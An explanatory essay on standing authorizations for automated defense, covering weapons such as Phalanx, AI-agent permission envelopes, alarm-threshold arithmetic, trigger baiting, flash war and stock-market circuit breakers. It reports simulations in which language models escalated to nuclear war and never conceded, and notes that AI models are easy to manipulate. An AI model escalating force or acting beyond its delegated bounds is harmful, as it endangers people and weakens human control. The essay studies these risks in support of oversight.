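# Standing authorizations and pre-delegated automatic responses for defensive AI

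## What it means to authorize a response in advance

A standing authorization is permission that people give in advance for a defined response to a defined kind of event. It lasts until they withdraw it or it expires. One clear example involves the Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft at close range. A sailor normally controls it directly. When more threats come in than a person can track, the operator can switch the gun to an automatic mode, in which it fires at whatever meets its criteria without further human approval. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds human judgment at two moments before the gun fires, when a commander authorizes the use of the system to protect the ship and when an operator switches it to automatic mode.

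The commander therefore approves a rule, which describes a kind of event without specifying when or where the next one will occur. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by a Stockholm peace research institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats this as the core problem with autonomous weapons. The surroundings trigger the weapon, so its user neither knows nor chooses the particular target, moment or place. But that ignorance is also the reason to give permission in advance, since a commander who knew exactly when and where the missile would arrive could order that one shot.

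### The parts of a standing authorization

Anyone who authorizes a response in advance has to settle eight matters, whether they write them down or leave them to habit. The table lists these matters, using the invented example of a company that lets its security software block internet addresses used to try stolen passwords in bulk.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor | Who has the right to give the permission | The company's head of security |
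| Trigger | The observed condition that sets off the response | 500 failed logins from one address within a minute |
| Response | What the machine then does | It blocks that address |
| Bounds | Which targets, what force, where, for how long and how often | Outside addresses only, one hour each, at most 200 blocks a day |
| Supervision | Who watches and can stop it | The analyst on duty |
| Revocation | How the permission ends early | The analyst or the head of security turns the rule off |
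| Expiry | When it lapses by itself | After 90 days, unless the head of security renews it |
| Answerability | Who answers for errors | The head of security |

Bounds are the main way to keep a response close to what the people who authorized it intended. For weapons, Boulanin and colleagues list limits on the type of target, the task, the duration, the area and the effects, together with a means of deactivation. They also list limits on the surroundings, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians. The limit on how often a response may run is easy to forget. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, a conceptual paper on AI agents in institutions, Armesto and Kolb (2026) point out that individually permissible steps can be impermissible together. For example, a person may be allowed to draft payments and to approve them, but not to do both for the same payment. In the password example,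 one wrong block annoys a customer. Without the cap of 200 a day, ten thousand wrong blocks in an hour could cut the company off from its customers, even though each block obeyed the rule.

Recent designs for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, show how revocation and expiry can work in practice. In *Before the Tool Call* (2026), a fixed set of rules returns "allow", "deny" or "escalate" for each action the agent attempts. The check uses no AI model, so the same inputs always give the same answer. The answer is "deny" if the agent's credentials have expired or been suspended, or if the rules are unavailable. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds conditions that can lapse while the general permission stands. For example, an agent may place orders of up to $10,000, but the system holds an $8,000 order if a required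 compliance clearance is missing and refuses it if someone has withdrawn the clearance. Refusal by default suits a purchasing agent, but in a defensive system, a permission that lapses unnoticed leaves the ship or the network without its fast defense.

The field agrees more on who answers for errors than on anything else. A United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed in 2019 that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted in Boulanin and colleagues). *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that US policy places a duty of care on the commanders and operators who authorize, direct or operate such weapons. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, distinguishes three human roles. An operator approves individual actions, a supervisor watches the machine and can halt it, and an accountable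 owner sets policy on what the machine may do by itself and answers for the outcome. Under a standing authorization, the operator has little left to do, and responsibility falls mainly on the owner. Ghanem therefore allows only people to change the machine's limits.

### Neighboring arrangements

Standing authorization is easy to confuse with three other ways of dividing work between people and machines. If the security software reports a suspicious address and suggests a block, it only recommends, and a person decides and acts. If it prepares the block and waits for a click, a person approves each case. If the company tells it to keep the network safe by whatever means seem best, it has open discretion, because nobody has decided beforehand which responses are acceptable or where it must stop.

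A standing authorization draws that line. Armesto and Kolb give it a formal shape under the name "delegation envelope", a region of actions that an institution has approved beforehand. An action *a* lies inside the envelope if it passes four tests at once:

meaning(*a*) and evidence(*a*) and method(*a*) and authority(*a*)

To be authorized in advance, an action must be what the institution asked for, rest on evidence the institution accepts, follow a permitted procedure, and fall within the powers of whoever performs it. Actions that pass all four tests form an envelope. The agent acts on its own inside the envelope and asks first at its edge. Outside it, the agent refers the matter upward or does nothing. For example, a security agent may be allowed to isolate an infected computer but not to delete its data. Tightening any test can only shrink the envelope, provided nobody adds new actions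 or tools at the same time.

A standing authorization can also be given to a person. In predelegation, a superior authorizes a subordinate in advance to make a decision under stated conditions. Armed forces have used it for far larger decisions than firing a ship's gun. The subordinate judges whether the conditions hold, which leaves room for good sense and human error that a fixed trigger does not.

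### When asking a person is useless

The case for advance permission rests on time. Let *H* be the time from the start of an attack until it does harm, *D* the time needed to detect it, *P* the time a person needs to take in the situation and decide, and *A* the time the response needs to take effect. Asking a person is useless when

*H* < *D* + *P* + *A*

The time available to respond can be very short. A missile flying at 600 miles an hour covers eight miles in 48 seconds and the last mile in six. Lendon reports in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* that on January 30, 2024, a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* quotes an account that US destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more. Ballistic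 missiles leave even less time. In Rev's broadcast transcript *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper put their speed at about 3,000 miles an hour, fast enough to cover eight miles in less than ten seconds.

Of the three terms on the right, engineers can do the least about *P*. Training speeds up drilled reactions, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) argues that it does not speed up reflection, which is what people usually have in mind when they ask for human control over force. If twenty attacks arrive together and one person takes them in turn, the last waits for twenty decisions. People could shrink *P* by clicking faster, but then their approval would stop being a judgment. Ghanem argues that approving every action at high volume breeds complacency and catches fewer errors than checking a sample of well-bounded automatic actions.

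If *M* is the time a machine needs to establish that the trigger has occurred, advance permission is worth having only when

*D* + *M* + *A* ≤ *H* < *D* + *P* + *A*

If the time available is above that range, there is time to ask someone. If it is below the range, even the machine is too late, and only protection already in place will help, such as armor or a closed network port. Ghanem's test uses nearly the same quantity, the ratio of the time available for a decision to the time a competent person needs for review. When the ratio is below one, a person can't approve each action, so the choice is between bounded automatic action and no automation. Ghanem's scheme allows for the second option, since the machine may not take an action that lies outside the agreed bounds and cannot wait for approval. Even when the inequality shows that asking is useless, an automatic response may be unwise.

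### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about automation usually sort these arrangements by the person's role. With a person "in the loop", the machine acts only after someone approves the particular action. With a person "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while someone supervises and can stop it. With people "out of the loop", the machine acts by itself and people learn of it afterwards, if at all.

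The labels are not firmly settled. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets without an operator doing anything more. That covers weapons with a person on the loop as well as weapons with nobody watching. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people routinely confuse the narrower categories. The definition may also change soon, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the new text should cover both weapons and the software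 that chooses targets and commands other weapons. If it does, one decision to switch on such software could authorize everything the software commands.

Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, would drop terms like "human in the loop", except perhaps for nuclear weapons. The directive requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force but does not contain that phrase, and people can exercise the judgment before the weapon strikes. Horowitz's example is an air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to find its target where radio links do not work. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch, so people are out of the loop when it hits. But a commander has authorized the use of force and an operator has launched the missile, much as with the radar-guided missiles already in service.

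Labels such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's role when the machine acts. They don't show who decided to switch it on, what that person knew, or how narrow the bounds were. Two systems may both count as out of the loop even if a commander spent a week setting the limits of one and somebody left the other running by default. An operator in the loop who has two seconds for each approval may have less influence over events than the person who wrote the trigger. Still, Horowitz's argument has a weakness, because an earlier decision carries human judgment only as far as the person who made it could foresee the consequences. Boulanin and colleagues worry about this limit.

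### The problem for defensive AI

Defensive AI means an AI system used to detect and stop attacks by others, including attacks made with AI. Lack of skill is no longer the obvious obstacle. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68 percent of those they found, as Ghanem recounts. They also discovered 18 flaws that nobody had planted. But the contest organizers had set the tasks and the rules. On a live network, someone has to authorize the system to act, even when its judgment is correct. Armesto and Kolb describe a security agent that correctly identifies a compromised computer but has no authority to delete anything on it.

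A defensive AI that enforces on its own judgment therefore lacks authority, and one that must wait for approval may act too late because of the timing inequality. Advance authorization is the proposed middle path, in which people with the right to decide do so beforehand, at their own pace, and the AI later carries out their decision at machine speed.

In 2023 Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, developed the idea of an "advance control directive" for machines, asking whether people could "stand outside of real time and authorise actions for autonomous systems" and still be responsible for them. The idea is modelled on the advance care directives that patients have signed since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding once they can no longer speak for themselves. A commander first rehearses with the machine in simulation, with fast systems slowed down until a person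 can work through each choice. The commander then signs a document that covers, among other things, the machine's capabilities, permitted missions and required records, the legal framework, the commander's tolerance for risk, and the division of responsibility with the manufacturer. Autonomous operations against cyberattacks are among Devitt's less controversial examples.

Devitt acknowledges that medical care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes in ways that nobody planned for, but argues that people can confine a machine to a narrow set of functions and that it will not change its mind about the agreement. This answers only part of the problem, because circumstances also change in a conflict, and an adversary changes them on purpose. Devitt also designs the directive for periods when nobody can reach the machine, and the proposed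 contents include no separate entry for revoking the directive. A defender of computer networks will usually be in a better position because the machine is still within reach.

Others have since reached much the same idea from civilian software. In Ghanem's "pre-authorised action envelope", an accountable person defines in advance what the machine may do at speed, chiefly actions that the organization can undo in tolerable time, and people audit the results afterwards. Armesto and Kolb observe that institutions already delegate this way, by ratifying rules instead of every action. These proposals are all still designs. Devitt offers a method without specific legal requirements, Armesto and Kolb a research agenda, and Ghanem a framework whose central claims are hypotheses to test. The older standing authorizations in markets, fleets, armies and networks, by contrast, have a history of use.

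Two tests apply to each of them. The first is whether the response comes in time, meaning that *D* + *M* + *A* stays within *H* under real conditions. The second is whether the response remains under human authority. This requires that it keep to what people with the right to decide actually decided, that they can still withdraw the permission, and that someone is accountable when it goes wrong. A written rule alone does not ensure that a response passes the second test. Armesto and Kolb note that "authorized" in their scheme means only that an action conforms to the policy in force, and the policy may be bad.

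## Choosing a trigger: false alarms, reversibility and provocation

A timely response can still hit the wrong target. Whoever writes the trigger must decide, before seeing any cases, how often that will happen.

### When an alarm justifies a response

Suppose an alarm has just gone off, and let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way, given that signal. Let C_F be the harm of responding to nothing, and C_M the harm that a response would avert if the attack is real. Damage that the attack would do anyway does not count towards C_M. Responding carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × C_F, and holding back carries *p* × C_M. So a response is worth its errors when

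*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) reaches the same test, expressed as odds. The odds of a real attack, *p* / (1 − *p*), must exceed the loss from acting by mistake divided by the loss from mistakenly failing to act.

People easily overestimate *p*, because even when a detector is nearly always right, most of its alarms can still be false. Suppose one check in a million involves a real attack, and the detector catches 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm once in every 10,000 checks of harmless activity. A million checks then produce about 100 false alarms and about one real one, so only about 1 percent of alarms are real.

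Whether a 1 percent chance that an alarm is real justifies acting on it depends on the response. Suppose an attack would do 1,000 units of avoidable harm and a mistaken halt would do 1 unit. Halting is then justified when the chance of a real attack is above about 0.1 percent, so 1 percent is easily enough. Over a million checks, mistaken halts would do about 100 units of harm and correct ones would prevent about 990. If the response is instead lethal and does as much harm by mistake as the attack would have done, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Over the same million checks, the defender would do about 100,000 units of harm to prevent 990.

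Making the detector more sensitive does not solve this. Schelling describes a warning system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. Money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but at any given level of spending, reducing one generally increases the other.

### Reversibility, second sensors and delay

With a hundred false alarms for every real one, a mistaken response must do at most a hundredth of the harm that a correct one prevents. Acting faster raises C_M, but no response can prevent more than the whole damage of the attack. If a response already prevents half the harm, perfect speed can only double C_M. Making the response reversible lowers C_F, usually by a much larger factor. Locking a customer's account for ten minutes, for example, may do a thousandth of the harm of deleting it. Once a response is fast enough to be useful, reversibility therefore tends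 to matter more than further speed, which is consistent with Ghanem's emphasis on reversible actions. But someone still has to find the error, because a lock that keeps renewing without review eventually harms the customer as much as a deletion.

A defender can also raise *p*, by asking for a second signal or by waiting. The table continues the example.

| Arrangement | Real alarms per million checks | False alarms per million checks | Chance that an alarm is real |
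|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| One sensor, plus a delay in which nine false alarms in ten clear up | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| Two sensors that must agree, where one false alarm in 100 fools both | 0.98 | 1 | 49% |
| Two sensors that must agree, with fully independent errors | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring a second sensor of the same quality to agree lifts the lethal response over its threshold if the two sensors' errors are independent, but the defender then misses 2 percent of attacks instead of 1. If one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that triggers both sensors, such as a flock of birds that shows up on two radars, the lethal response falls below its threshold again. Testing can hardly confirm that the errors are independent, because independent sensors would agree on a false alarm only once in 100 million checks.

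Delay works when false alarms tend to clear up by themselves and there is time to spare. In the timing inequality, the wait has to fit into the part of *H* left after detection, the machine's check and the response. If a mistaken halt causes a loss of 20 units, the threshold is about 2 percent, so halting immediately is not worthwhile. Halting after the delay in the table is worthwhile, even if a tenth of the damage occurs during the wait.

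### Precise triggers and vague ones

Legal scholars have long argued about how exact a command should be. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. Likewise, "500 failed logins from one address within a minute" is a rule, and "block addresses that behave like attackers" is a standard.

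People can predict what the precise trigger will do, test it, and check later whether the software followed it. But it will sometimes act when it shouldn't or fail to act when it should. It would block a university whose students all share one address on the morning their passwords expire, and it would miss an attacker who stops at 499 tries. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer describes a rule as a generalization that people keep applying even where its purpose calls for a different result. The vague trigger could get both cases right if whoever applies it has good judgment. But that person or AI system would then be making the decision that people had tried to make in advance.

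Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) separates how precise a command is from when its content is decided. A trigger can therefore become more detailed without becoming vague. For example, the company can list shared addresses as exceptions, or count failures across many addresses at once. Each refinement takes work to write and test, so it is worthwhile mainly for cases that are common enough to foresee.

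### Opponents who know the trigger

The example so far assumes that attacks occur at a fixed rate of one in a million, whatever the defender does. Real attackers choose when and how to attack, and they too can anticipate how a predictable trigger will respond.

An adversary's simplest response to a known trigger is to stay just below it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) considers what might happen if states could anticipate the responses that each other's AI systems will recommend. That might prevent miscalculation, but adversaries could also "toe the line while remaining short of escalation". The paper suggests leaving some randomness in the model. The password software, for instance, could pick a new random limit between 200 and 500 failures every hour. An attacker who wanted to be certain of avoiding the trigger would then have to stay below 200. However,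 the company would have more false alarms, and its head of security could no longer say exactly what the rule will do on a given day.

An opponent can also flood the trigger with decoys. If someone adds 900 decoy alarms to the 100 false ones in every million checks, the share of real alarms drops just below 0.1 percent, and even the halt that causes little disruption is no longer worthwhile. An attacker can also exploit limits on the response. If the system can make only 200 blocks a day, an attacker can use them up with decoys in the morning and start the real attack in the afternoon.

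An opponent can also set off the trigger on purpose so that the response does the damage. A rival firm could send 500 wrong passwords through the network of the company's largest customer, and the software would cut that customer off. One danger of automated nuclear launch, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), is that an outsider might hack the system to start a war between two of its own enemies.

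C_F can be the cost of an average mistake when errors happen by chance, but it should be the cost of the worst mistake when an opponent can bait the trigger, because the opponent will look for that one. If blocking an ordinary customer costs 1 unit but blocking a hospital costs 200, the threshold for a trigger that anyone can bait should be about 17 percent rather than 0.1 percent. The easiest fix is usually to take the hospital off the list of permitted targets. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* concludes more broadly that because AI models are easy to manipulate, it is unwise to give them much authority over such decisions, even for people who fear miscommunication most.

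### When automatic systems answer each other

Errors do even more harm if the response reaches an opponent who also has a trigger. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines this problem. He wrote it for RAND, a US policy research institute, and it became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. It begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both may prefer that the burglar just leave. Yet either may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, or that the other is afraid of being shot and will therefore shoot first.

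Schelling first tests whether such fears compound. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack *w*, being surprised −*w*, and simultaneous attack 0. Each side knows the probability *q* that the other will attack without good reason, whether from irrationality or by accident. Striking is then worth (1 − *q*) × *w*, and waiting is worth (1 − *q*) − *q* × *w*. Waiting is better as long as *q* < 1 − *w*. If *w* is 0.5, both sides hold back until *q* reaches 50 percent. If *q* is high enough to make one side strike, the other sees this and strikes as well. Below that level, fear of the other side's fear surprisingly gives neither side any further reason to attack, so the danger does not build gradually.

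The spiral returns when both sides depend on imperfect warning systems. A side that thinks an attack has become more likely will sensibly accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. The threshold formula gives the same result, because a higher rate of attack raises *p* for every signal, including faint ones. But in Schelling's model a false alarm sets off a real attack, so the other side is now in more danger and loosens its own trigger. Schelling calls this the "rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness in facing the burglar". Two defenders can therefore both apply the formula correctly and leave each other less safe. Suppose each side raises its chance of a mistaken attack by half of any increase on the other side. If one side's chance initially rises by 1 percentage point, the total increase settles at about 1.3 points on that side and 0.7 on the other. If each side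 instead responds with more than the full increase, the increases keep growing.

As one remedy, Schelling suggests that a side may gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack. For defensive AI, the nearest equivalent is a response confined to one's own systems. Isolating one's own computers gives a rival little to fear, even if it often happens by mistake, whereas an automatic counterattack gives the rival a reason to make its own trigger more sensitive. Being able to wait has a similar effect, because forces secure enough not to react in haste allow the enemy to be less quick to react too, according to a passage on accidental war reproduced on the blog Isegoria.

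Speed adds a separate danger. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, calls it "flash war", by analogy with the 2010 stock market Flash Crash. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he asks whether military systems could interact so fast that they escalate in ways humans struggle to control. He notes in Foreign Policy (2018) that regulators can take a stock offline when its price moves too quickly, but that battlefields have no such circuit breaker. Rival armies have no common regulator that could install one.

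Automatic responses can escalate into a war that nobody wants. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which leaders try to look tough by programming stricter border-defense policies into their drones. Each violation triggers an automatic counterattack that goes slightly deeper into the other side's territory, which violates that side's boundary in turn. If each response is 10 percent stronger than the last and the two systems together respond once a second, the sixtieth response is about 300 times as strong as the original incident. If each response is 10 percent weaker, the exchange has nearly died out by then. Keeping each response weaker than its provocation and limiting the number of responses therefore gives much of the protection of a circuit breaker without requiring the rival's consent, but only if the defender's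 machines can measure the provocation correctly.

### Evidence from wargames and simulations

The best-known test of these fears is the wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. It was set in a future where China dominated its region and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All sides had AI and autonomous systems. According to Wong in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the designers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would also cause escalation at machine speed. They had speculated that robots might destroy only each other and that nobody would care much. Instead, the machines escalated in ways that the players had not expected and could not manage, until people died in the scenario, which Wong recalls made it "a different game."

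In the report's game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also switched their systems between levels of autonomy to show resolve. Turning on an automatic mode therefore sent a message to the other side as well as providing defense, and an opponent might read a purely precautionary switch as a threat. According to the report, machines will probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. These findings come from one exploratory game, in which the designers' assumptions about future machines shaped what the machines did. The game shows that people can lose control of such a crisis, but not how likely that is.

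CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports contrary results from a more controlled exercise, a set of crisis simulations in early 2023 designed as a randomized trial. The simulations varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and they kept trying to combine diplomatic, economic and other instruments. But the trial tested how people react to uncertainty about a rival's AI, not how two automatic responses interact, so it provides little evidence about flash war.

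In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident, so the opponent saw only the action. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times after an accident replaced its less extreme choice with the highest option on the scale. A mistaken response to a false alarm likewise looks like a deliberate attack to its target.

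In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear threat or strike, and no model ever made even a minimal concession. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, though, so Payne cannot fully separate their effects. The models could also choose any action, unlike a machine working within narrow bounds, and newer models have since replaced them.

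Inconsistency is a further problem. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on thousands of variants of 151 expert-written scenarios. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for one model to 23 percent for another. Each question was asked five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The order of the options was shuffled on every run, which may account for part of the disagreement. Even so, a model this inconsistent would make a poor trigger, since neither its owner nor a rival could know beforehand what it would do.

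Participants in crisis exercises seem to want decisions made early. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's 2025 exercises on a crisis involving AI and cyberattacks. Participants' priorities included having a detailed response plan before the crisis hit, though a plan still leaves room for someone to decide not to follow it.

### The case for certainty

The main argument against this caution is that the certainty of automatic responses can prevent attacks. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Schwartz and Horowitz apply this logic, which goes back to Schelling, to nuclear threats. A leader may shrink from carrying out a suicidal threat, but a computer will carry it out unless it has been programmed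 not to.

They tested the idea with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Respondents in Britain first read that Vladimir Putin had issued a vague warning against using missiles or strike aircraft. They then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat. Half read that Putin would decide whether to carry it out, and half that an AI system would launch automatically. Among 800 members of the public, the automatic threat raised the perceived likelihood of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points more than the threat that left the decision to Putin. Twenty percent of those who read the automatic threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 11 percent of those who read the other. A second study of about 1,060 people, with milder wording, also found the automatic threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically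 significant.

Members of Parliament reacted differently. In a sample of 117, automation made no significant difference to how credible they found the threat, but it made them about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when the threat was automated, or may have found it easier to justify backing down. The public also thought accidental nuclear use was about 13 points more likely under automation, while MPs saw no significant difference. The results give the deterrence argument some support, but they come from a survey about a fictional crisis, and Schwartz and Horowitz stress that they do not recommend such systems.

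A certain response deters only opponents who know the trigger, and they can also stay below it or set it off deliberately. It does not prevent false alarms from sources such as seagulls. But the threshold formula judges each alarm separately, so it leaves out the attacks that a response deters. Suppose the low-harm halt is so reliable that nine in ten attackers give up. Real attacks fall to one in ten million checks, and the chance that an alarm is real falls just below the halt's threshold of 0.1 percent. By the formula, the halt is no longer worth its errors, but if the company turned it off, the attackers would return. Keeping the halt results in about 101 units of harm per million checks, compared with 1,000 without it.

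Deterrence cannot, however, make up for the lethal response's mistakes, which cause losses of about 100,000 units per million checks. Deterring every attack would prevent losses of only 1,000 units.

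## Trading halts in stock markets

Stock exchanges have long used trading pauses, which do little harm when they turn out to be mistakes. Since 1988, US exchanges have had a standing authorization, called the market-wide circuit breaker, to stop all share trading when prices fall far enough in one day. A computer compares a stock index with a threshold, and trading stops if the index has fallen that far, without anyone deciding on the day whether to stop it.

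### From the trigger to the reopening

The index is the S&P 500, which tracks the share prices of 500 large US companies. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading and investment firms, describes the sequence. Early each morning, the processor that distributes US trading data calculates the values 7, 13 and 20 percent below the index's previous close. From 9:30 a.m., when regular trading opens, it receives a new index value every second. The response depends on the size of the fall and the time of day.

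| Fall from the previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | At or after 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

When the index reaches a threshold, the processor sends a message and each stock's home exchange halts that stock. Each of the two shorter halts can happen only once a day, so the market can't stop repeatedly around the same level. A short halt that began after 3:25 p.m. would leave little time to reopen before the market closes at 4 p.m.

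Traders can still enter and cancel orders during a halt, but the exchange does not match them, so bids can end up higher than offers. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (Connault, 2020), a study published by the exchange IEX, reports that just before one reopening in March 2020, the highest bid for a popular technology fund was $205 and the lowest offer was $187. Normal trading would have removed this mismatch at once. An auction at the end of the halt settles such orders at a single price. Other exchanges wait until the home exchange has reopened the stock, so 15 minutes is a minimum.

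The circuit breaker has to cover related markets too, or sellers will move to them. Options exchanges halt when the stock exchanges do. In March 2020, CME, the Chicago exchange where S&P 500 futures trade, still halted them manually after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. Options exchanges also let through about 5,000 trades after the halts had begun, but later cancelled them.

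### Price bands on single stocks

One company's shares can collapse while the index barely moves, so a separate mechanism, known as limit up-limit down, blocks trades in a stock outside a band around its recent price. The SEC, the federal regulator of securities markets, explains that the recent price is the average over the preceding five minutes. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study from the European Union's securities regulator, gives the US bands as 5, 10 or 20 percent either way, depending on the stock's price, with a separate formula for the cheapest shares.

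If the best quoted prices stay at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. A mistyped order or a momentary lack of buyers usually clears up within seconds, and the band prevents bad trades until it does. But if the company has announced a large loss, the price needs to move, and the pause allows trading to reopen at a new level. The 15-second wait avoids halting trading over brief problems, and it delays a needed pause only slightly.

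### Who makes the rules

The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, jointly write the rules and any changes to them, which the SEC approves or rejects. The current market-wide rules began in 2012 as a pilot with a sunset clause, which ends an authorization on a set date unless someone renews it. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made them permanent on March 16, 2022, two days before the pilot would have expired.

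That approval took more than eight months. The New York Stock Exchange had applied in July 2021, but the SEC objected that its plan for testing the breaker did not provide for continuing checks on the design or require the exchange to take part. The exchange rewrote the proposal. The permission no longer expires automatically, but the exchanges must now report to the SEC within six months of any halt and review the mechanism whenever the market falls by 5 percent, even if trading does not halt. They must also take part in every industry-wide test.

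### Learning from crashes

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 percent. A presidential commission under Nicholas Brady partly blamed a hedging strategy called portfolio insurance. Its users had to sell more futures as share prices fell, which could push prices down further and require still more selling, according to Kodres's *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* Later studies have questioned how much this mattered. The commission's case for circuit breakers did not depend on the strategy's role in the crash, because trading had broken down anyway, and haphazardly. The Brady report concluded that it was "far better to design and implement coherent, coordinated circuit breaker mechanisms in advance".

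The first version of the circuit breaker, approved in 1988, halted trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points (then about 12 percent) and for two hours if it fell 400 (about 19 percent). But share prices rose, and by July 1996 a fall of 250 points was only 4.5 percent. The breaker had become more than twice as sensitive without anyone deciding to change it. Regulators raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, which still left them far below the original percentages.

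The breaker triggered for the first time on October 27, 1997. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54 percent, and trading stopped for half an hour. After it resumed, the index fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff later found that the Dow had fallen by as large a percentage as the first threshold on 11 earlier days since 1945, and found little sign of the shortage of buyers that would justify a halt. The halt was in effect a false alarm, although the breaker had followed its rule exactly. The thresholds were also so close together that the first halt may have encouraged people to sell before the second. In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point values with falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent.

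Those thresholds proved too high on May 6, 2010. In the Flash Crash, the Dow was down about 9 percent by 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. About one security in seven fell more than 10 percent below its 2:40 price, and some traded for a penny. The market-wide breaker did not trigger because the fall never reached 10 percent. A slightly larger fall would not have triggered it either, since the rules then allowed no halt for a 10 percent fall after 2:30 p.m.

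A much smaller mechanism did act at about 2:45, when CME's system automatically paused trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds after they had rapidly fallen 5 percent. The recovery began just afterwards, which suggests that the pause helped, though buyers might have returned anyway. People can't reconsider anything in five seconds, but trading programs can update their prices and place new orders. The Flash Crash was over so quickly that a halt meant to give people time to think would have had to start almost at once to be useful.

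The exchanges responded by adding protection for individual stocks. They first paused trading in a stock for five minutes if it moved 10 percent within five minutes, then replaced these pauses with the price bands, which can block a bad trade before it happens. In 2012 they also changed the market-wide breaker to its present thresholds, based it on the broader S&P 500, and shortened the first halt, which could last up to an hour, to 15 minutes.

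The single-stock pauses caused problems of their own on August 24, 2015. More than a thousand occurred that day, although the S&P 500 never fell far enough for a market-wide halt. Most were in exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like stocks but whose value depends on what the fund owns. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. But many of those holdings were halted or not yet open, so dealers could not tell what the funds were worth. Many stopped quoting prices, and some funds fell far below the value of their assets. Each pause was correct on its own, but the combined effect was harmful, much as Armesto and Kolb warn that permitted steps can add up to something nobody would permit.

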